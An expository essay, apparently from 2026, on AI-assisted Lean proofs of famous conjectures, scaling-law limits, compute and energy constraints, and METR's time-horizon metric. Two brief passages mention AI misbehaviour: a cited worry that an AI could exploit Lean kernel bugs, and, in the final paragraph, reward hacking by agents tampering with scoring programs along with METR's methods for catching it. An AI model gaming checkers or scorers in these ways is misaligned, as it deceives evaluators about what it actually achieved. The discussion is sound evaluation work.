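In a Lean proof, every step has to follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition that an even number is twice some whole number. The two numbers are therefore 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*), and that is again twice a whole number. A textbook proof would stop there, but Lean also needs the rule that justifies taking out the 2, although its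 automated commands can often find such rules. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof in the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

Mathematicians can still go wrong by trusting a Lean certificate. The formal statement may differ subtly from the famous problem, in which case Lean has certified the wrong theorem. Lean's kernel may also contain a bug. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that past bugs had allowed "proofs" that 0 equals 1, and thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, though he saw no sign that one had. As of 20 November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

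### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The chance that a number near *x* is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of *x*. Adding up these chances for all the numbers below a limit estimates how many of them are prime. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis states, roughly, that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. For a limit of one million, that square root is 1,000.

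On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, years before most forecasters expected one. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which deals with the worry about bugs in Lean's kernel.

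*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the exported proof. Finding the proof took far longer. Mathematics is so well suited to AI because proofs are much faster to check than to find.

A certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but doesn't explain why. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide to the argument for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements without proving any of them outright. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a specialist who had read Alpöge's short outline said that it seemed to be the work of "an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

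### How much of the work was human?

Two days after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had achieved it alone. He pointed out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided Claude for months.

The evidence supports him on this. Quanta Magazine also judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need the expert who guided it. Claude had already tried the problem in August. According to Anthropic, the model failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a related new result, which it offered to write up as a paper.

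*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. One of their arguments depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge wrote that he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simplified problem, and found the right setting for them. Claude then suggested how to imitate multiplicity with a very long chain of constructions known as theta lifts. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he also credits himself with choosing the strategy. If he is right, Claude did more than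 fill in the details of a human plan, though it did not choose the plan alone.

Claude's part in this proof does not show whether AI always needs such guidance. OpenAI's release of 6 October is a better test. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article which says that the release contained results on 372 open problems, most of them from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of computation on average, and very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. People still chose the problems, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, but months of expert guidance would be hard to fit into that process.

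One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles where some assignment satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every assignment breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture matters for practical problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard fast method guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that improving on that guarantee is NP-hard.

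Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. Her husband published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, but she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of storing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors, and such codes are central to proofs of this kind. The new one was neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected. Her judgement carries weight because she knew the earlier attempts and had little reason to overpraise a system that had reached the result before her.

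Human researchers were also making progress on the problem where OpenAI's model succeeded. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Still, Moshkovitz's reaction makes it hard to claim that the model only rearranged known arguments.

### Does the ability depend on Lean?

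Marcus's second point was that Alpöge and Claude had relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of formal mathematics in Mathlib, the work of hundreds of people or more. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He had raised a related doubt in October in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, and that outsiders could not tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics.

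Leech and colleagues supplied an approximate failure rate three days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234, which is a success rate of about 6%.

Lean seems to matter more for trusting proofs than for finding them. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra produced the company's first batch of ten results in August. The company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, indicates that the model found the arguments first and then translated them into Lean. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

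None of this shows how OpenAI trained the model, so Marcus's complaint about secrecy is still valid. The company may have used Lean to score millions of practice attempts, and a model trained that way might be far better at mathematics than at anything else.

### Is it another Deep Blue?

Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He described that victory as an amazing, special-purpose use of brute force that did not carry over to much else. By contrast, when AI settled a prize problem about the equations of fluid motion earlier in 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning a profound change, according to Scientific American.

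Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model. Rubinstein used it both to run his checks of the Riemann proof and to help write his guide. Brute force also poorly describes most of the October results. It works best for finding counterexamples, where one lucky find is enough, and Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372.

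The length of the Riemann proof made brute force look more plausible than it should have. Marcus cited a length of 250,000 pages. The next day Alpöge admitted that this figure was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein found that the short version also passed every check.

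Anthropic's result on invariant subspaces, released on 2 December, fits the comparison even less well. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps its own axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The origin alone and the whole space are trivial invariant subspaces. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor has any others in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space. Claude constructed an operator that has none.

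The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) noted in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). Researchers had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so a careless formal statement could have reproduced an old result. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the Lean version deals with Hilbert spaces, and three independent checkers accepted it. Anthropic credits the argument to an internal model and says its researchers confirmed the proof and improved the presentation. A short proof can still take a very long search to find, and the number of failed attempts is not public. But readers can follow a five-page proof, and Marcus's complaint about inelegance does not apply to it.

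### How one system can be both brittle and original

A puzzle test reports an average, so every failure lowers the score, while an open problem needs only one correct proof, and a checker can discard the wrong ones. OpenAI's October model failed to fully solve about 94% of its problems, produced some proofs that the company had to withdraw, and wrote an almost unreadable version of the Unique Games proof. Yet it also invented a code that surprised a leading specialist. A model that often fails puzzles may therefore still produce original ideas, but its next answer is not dependable just because it has proved a famous theorem.

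Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the hardest grid puzzles. If every attempt at every puzzle independently had that chance of success, 50 attempts at a puzzle would include at least one correct solution about 95% of the time. A program could pick it out instantly, since checking a finished grid is easy. The real figure would be lower than 95%, because a model tends to keep failing on the same puzzles.

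Without a checker, the user would have the same 50 attempts, perhaps three of them good, and no quick way to find those three. A lawyer choosing between draft contracts or a doctor choosing between treatment plans is much closer to this position than a mathematician with Lean is. The puzzle studies do not measure how models perform in such work either, since a computer could check the answer to every grid, tower and program in them.

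## Is scaling reaching its limits?

The systems that proved those theorems resulted from years of scaling, the practice of improving language models with more compute, more data and larger networks. Many sceptics accept that scaling has worked so far but expect it to stop, because each improvement costs more than the last and developers will run short of text, money or electricity. Whether they are right depends on how much extra compute improves the models and how long developers can keep adding it.

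### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The best known comes from the company then called DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They recorded each model's final error and fitted this formula:

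*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average error per token, the negative logarithm described in the first section. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having a finite network, and the third is the error added by having finite text. Both shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but neither reaches zero.

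Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted error is about 1.94. For a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, the two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted error falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needs 100 times the compute.

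| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Error, original formula | Error, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Under the original formula, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the error above 1.69. The first increase in the table lowers the error by 0.12 and the next by 0.06. The formula therefore predicted diminishing returns in 2022, and only a slower fall in error than it predicted would show that scaling has broken down.

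### What later researchers corrected

The last column of the table comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' software had stopped before it found the best constants, and rounding the constants for print made the fit worse. The new fit has a higher floor, 1.82, so the first hundredfold increase in compute produces a fall of about 0.09 instead of 0.12.

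The original paper also overstated its precision. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would take about 600,000 training runs to get an uncertainty range as narrow as the published one. In a separate check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the data points directly from the original paper's graphics file and found that the range should have been more than 40 times as wide.

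These corrections did not change the practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion, and they gave Chinchilla 20 tokens per parameter. Their faulty constants implied a ratio of about 70, but the corrected ones give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because the exponents for parameters and text are almost equal. Developers now often exceed the ratio on purpose. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run.

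Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions became less accurate the further they were extrapolated. The largest training runs of 2025 used over 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla, far outside the range of the original experiments, so the last row of the table is a rough guide at best.

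### Why a small fall in error can matter

Chinchilla shows that a small fall in error can matter a lot. DeepMind had earlier used about the same amount of compute to train Gopher, a model four times as large as Chinchilla, on about a fifth as much text. The original formula gives Gopher an error of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

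One reason is that the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, whatever the model knows. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in 1,000, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 60%. The error on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.5, but the average error drops by only 0.004. About 30 such improvements could fit within a drop of 0.12.

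Another reason is that small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing 50 independent steps from about 0.5% to about 60%.

The formula does not predict which skills a model will gain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models with the same error have the same abilities, provided that they learned from the same text. It also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's more general objection, summarised in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, is that people who say an ability "emerged" are admitting that they did not predict it. Her objection weakens confident forecasts that more compute will or won't bring a particular ability.

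### AI100's case that scaling is running into limits

Hooker also sat on the panel that made the most prominent recent case for limits. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, publishes a report every five years. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the 2026 report credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but finds it "running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel thinks new, high-quality data are running short and compute for the most advanced models costs too much. In the panel's view, further gains will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

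The panel wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five, and it did not predict that progress would stop.

### Will developers run out of text?

Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained with 100 times the compute should be trained on ten times as much text. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. Another tenfold increase would use much or all of that stock, and there would not be enough text for a further one. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI's projection that developers could exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032, and notes that some leading researchers think this has already happened.

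A developer with no more text to train on could still build a larger network, but would get less improvement for the money. If the developer started from the middle row of the table and used the next hundredfold increase in compute entirely to add parameters, it would get about half the improvement of balanced growth according to the original formula, or about three-quarters according to the corrected one. The network would have 70 trillion parameters and be extremely expensive to run.

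Developers can also train on the same text more than once. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), up to four passes work almost as well as new text, but each further pass adds less. This multiplies the effective supply of text a few times, though Epoch AI's projection already allows for some repetition.

The evidence on synthetic data, or text written by models, is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up pretraining, sometimes five to tenfold, but that the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic text do well on narrow tasks, but this success has not carried over to large general models. Synthetic data have been more useful in the later stages of training. Human text is also getting harder to separate from AI text. By one estimate, AI has produced more than half of newly published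 online content since January 2025.

Better selection of text is more promising, although Stanford HAI oversells it. Its example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an Allen Institute for AI model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI says the two models perform comparably on several benchmarks, including AIME, a math competition for American high-school students. But in its own chart for the 2025 AIME, an Olmo 3 model scores 78% and Grok 4 about 93%. That is a large gap, although 78% is impressive for such a small model.

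AI100's warning about data is therefore well founded for pretraining. Developers can get more out of the text they have, but nobody has shown that they can replace human text at the scale another hundredfold increase would need.

### Money, electricity and chips

Compute is still growing quickly. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Stanford HAI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months.

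That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown but says it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Large training runs also need many chips working together. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents in about the first ten months.

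At 2.5-fold a year, compute takes five years to grow a hundredfold. If one developer's training runs grew at that rate and the developer had enough text, the part of the error above the floor would fall by about 13% a year under the original formula. Compute is still growing, but not fast enough to repeat the sixfold jump of 2023 every year.

These figures show that companies have so far been willing to pay, but they do not refute AI100's complaint about cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five large technology companies' spending on buildings and equipment was on course in June 2026 to exceed, by the third quarter, the cash their businesses bring in. Growth on that scale increasingly depends on borrowing and investors.

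Developers may be able to spend less on research by replacing some expensive experiments with cheap ones. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, not final training runs, account for most of the cost of developing a model. They found that scaling laws hold even for networks with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. The law became accurate only after they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and with four combinations they could not see it at all. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

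Electricity could become the tightest limit. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than twice the figure a year earlier and close to New York state's peak demand. According to Stanford HAI, leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, an improvement of about 26% a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency by 26%, power has to double every year. At that rate, AI data centres would reach about 950 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Unless efficiency improves much faster, compute cannot keep growing at its current rate into the early 2030s.

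Local opposition may slow construction before then. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

The supply of chips is fragile because one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt scaling. In normal times, though, production can rise quickly. Shipments of the chips Broadcom makes with Google doubled in total computing power in one quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a more powerful design accounted for the rest of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China has less access to leading chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to the same page.

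### The falling price of a given performance

The strongest counterargument to AI100's point about cost is that an existing level of performance quickly gets cheaper. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that its cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 a year from now. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the price of lithium batteries.

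The rate depends heavily on the test. In 2025 Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues measured a fall of about 24-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems but only about threefold on the harder AIME. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable cheap models are. Developers often make these models by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI itself cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

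The price trend shows how cheaply developers can match last year's leading model, while the AI100 panel is concerned about the cost of building next year's. A company's costs for its newest model can soar while customers pay less for the old one. Lower prices matter most for how widely people use AI, but they also help at the frontier, because developers can afford to run a model for much longer on each problem.

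### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning and on letting models write more before they answer. OpenAI published early evidence of the returns in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and another against the compute used to answer. In each chart, every tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. Early gains are therefore inexpensive, but the cost rises quickly. If an answer costs one cent, two tenfold increases in compute raise the cost to $1, and four raise it to $100.

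The philosopher Toby Ord used these charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) to argue that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. By his reading, accuracy rose only half as steeply with training as with longer reasoning. An improvement that took 100 times as much reasoning would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Using estimates of the gains from pretraining, he concluded that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one past generation of GPT models to the next.

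Ord argued that developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute early on because they had started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole training run several times over. One reason reinforcement learning is inefficient is that it may provide a single right-or-wrong result after thousands of tokens, while pretraining gives the network feedback on every token. Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model rather than once, as with training.

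Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that Ord's main estimate rests on that one pair of charts and that the true returns may be higher. It adds that the cost of running a model at a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, which quickly reduces the extra cost of longer reasoning, though it concedes that the decline could slow. Hardware is also helping. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

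Better evidence on reinforcement learning appeared in October 2025, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve. In their formula, the share of the possible gain that a model has achieved after compute *C* is

1 / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

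Here *C*mid is the compute that achieves half the gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*mid achieves 91% of the gain and 100 times achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. The researchers could predict the results of a long run from its early part, much as scaling laws do for pretraining. Most changes to the training method only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, but some raised the ceiling.

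So reinforcement learning runs out of gains when the problems and the method stay fixed. To keep improving, developers need harder problems or better methods, and a reliable way to score the attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the versions without reinforcement learning solved more problems than the versions with it. In those experiments, the training seemed to make a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. But the models were small by current standards, and it is hard to see how a pretrained model could already have contained a solution such as the new code in the Unique Games proof.

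Ord's point about running costs matters more for some uses than for others. OpenAI probably spent hundreds of dollars on each of its October proofs, which is cheap for a solution to a famous problem but far too much for an email. Longer reasoning can therefore extend what the best systems achieve well before prices fall enough for it to change ordinary office work.

### Three earlier reports of a slowdown

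In March 2022, Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only observations that might not last, and that larger models would not overcome their problems with truth and reasoning. Later that month, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developors had been dividing their compute badly and could get much better models from the same amount. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and the far more capable GPT-4 the following March. Marcus was wrong that progress was about to stall, but larger models did continue to state falsehoods, as he predicted, and the pairing of language models with proof checkers resembles the hybrid systems he recommended.

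In the second round of reports, in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg said that OpenAI and its rivals were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. The reports were largely accurate about pretraining, but readers who took them to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down were mistaken. OpenAI released the model at the centre of the reports as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive and only modestly better than its predecessor, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers within months. But OpenAI had already introduced o1, a reasoning model, and in December 2024 it announced o3, a much stronger one. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results has risen faster since reasoning models appeared.

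GPT-5 set off the third round in August 2025. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* recounts Marcus's argument that anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but that detecting the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement. The comparison was misleading because OpenAI had released several models in between, including o1 and o3, so users had already become used to much of the improvement. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's cool reception was weak evidence about what a larger training run would achieve. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than even the faster trend since late 2024 would have predicted.

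Developers overcame the first slowdown by better balancing model size with the amount of training text, and the second by turning to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. AI100's panel expects another change of approach, and these two recoveries give some reason to agree. But a new approach can make up for a shortage of text more easily than a shortage of power, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all use the same chips and electricity.

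## Are capabilities still rising, and how is that measured?

Whether GPT-5 was a disappointment or one step in a quick series depends on how we measure progress. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time. Epoch AI notes that models tend to reach near-perfect scores within one to three years, after which the benchmark cannot distinguish a good model from a better one. Two projects try to cover longer periods. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index.

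### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR chose human completion time because it strongly predicted which tasks the models of the time could complete.

METR first times people on its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and a program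 marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

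Suppose a model completes 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Those rates are equally far from 50%, so on a logistic curve the 50% point lies midway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the midpoint is two doublings, or two hours, which is the model's 50% horizon. The same curve puts its 80% horizon at about 24 minutes. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at once, rather than to two task lengths.

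A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would be faster.

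### From minutes to hours

The first four rows of this table come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the estimate in the last row and revises a forecast Cotra had made only weeks earlier.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
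| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update left that long-run figure almost unchanged but found faster recent growth, with a doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

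At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months. The 89-day figure implies even faster growth than the November estimate, but METR gave no confidence interval for it, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

If a model has a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, tenfold annual growth would bring models to 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year later, and to a working year of 2,000 hours about eight months after that. This forecast assumes that tasks that take months get harder for models at the same rate as tasks that take hours. Nobody knows whether that is true, and METR's data cannot test it, because the longest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours and METR warns that even measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

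METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential in its early stages, so the good fit does not rule out a plateau.

A project that lasts for months may also differ in kind from a long test. METR counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A model with a modest horizon might finish a large project sooner than the trend implies if the work can be split, or later if it depends on other people and changing goals. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons already far exceed what OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work.

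### Few long tasks, estimated times and cheating

METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take eight hours or longer. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide for the same reason, which makes it hard to rank the model confidently against GPT-5. Even so, the lower end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is above the upper end for o3, which came out ten months earlier, so the progress since o3 is clear.

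The human times are also less reliable than they look, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by an analyst who writes as ErnestScribbler, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about these times. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

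The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks by the same proportion doesn't change it. If METR's human times were all half what they should be, correcting them would double every horizon but leave the growth rate the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change the trend. For example, METR might have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

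The choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The two estimates are statistically compatible but do not confirm each other, because the old and new suites share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

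Some successes are also false, because an agent can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and correct the scores. METR has also changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on.

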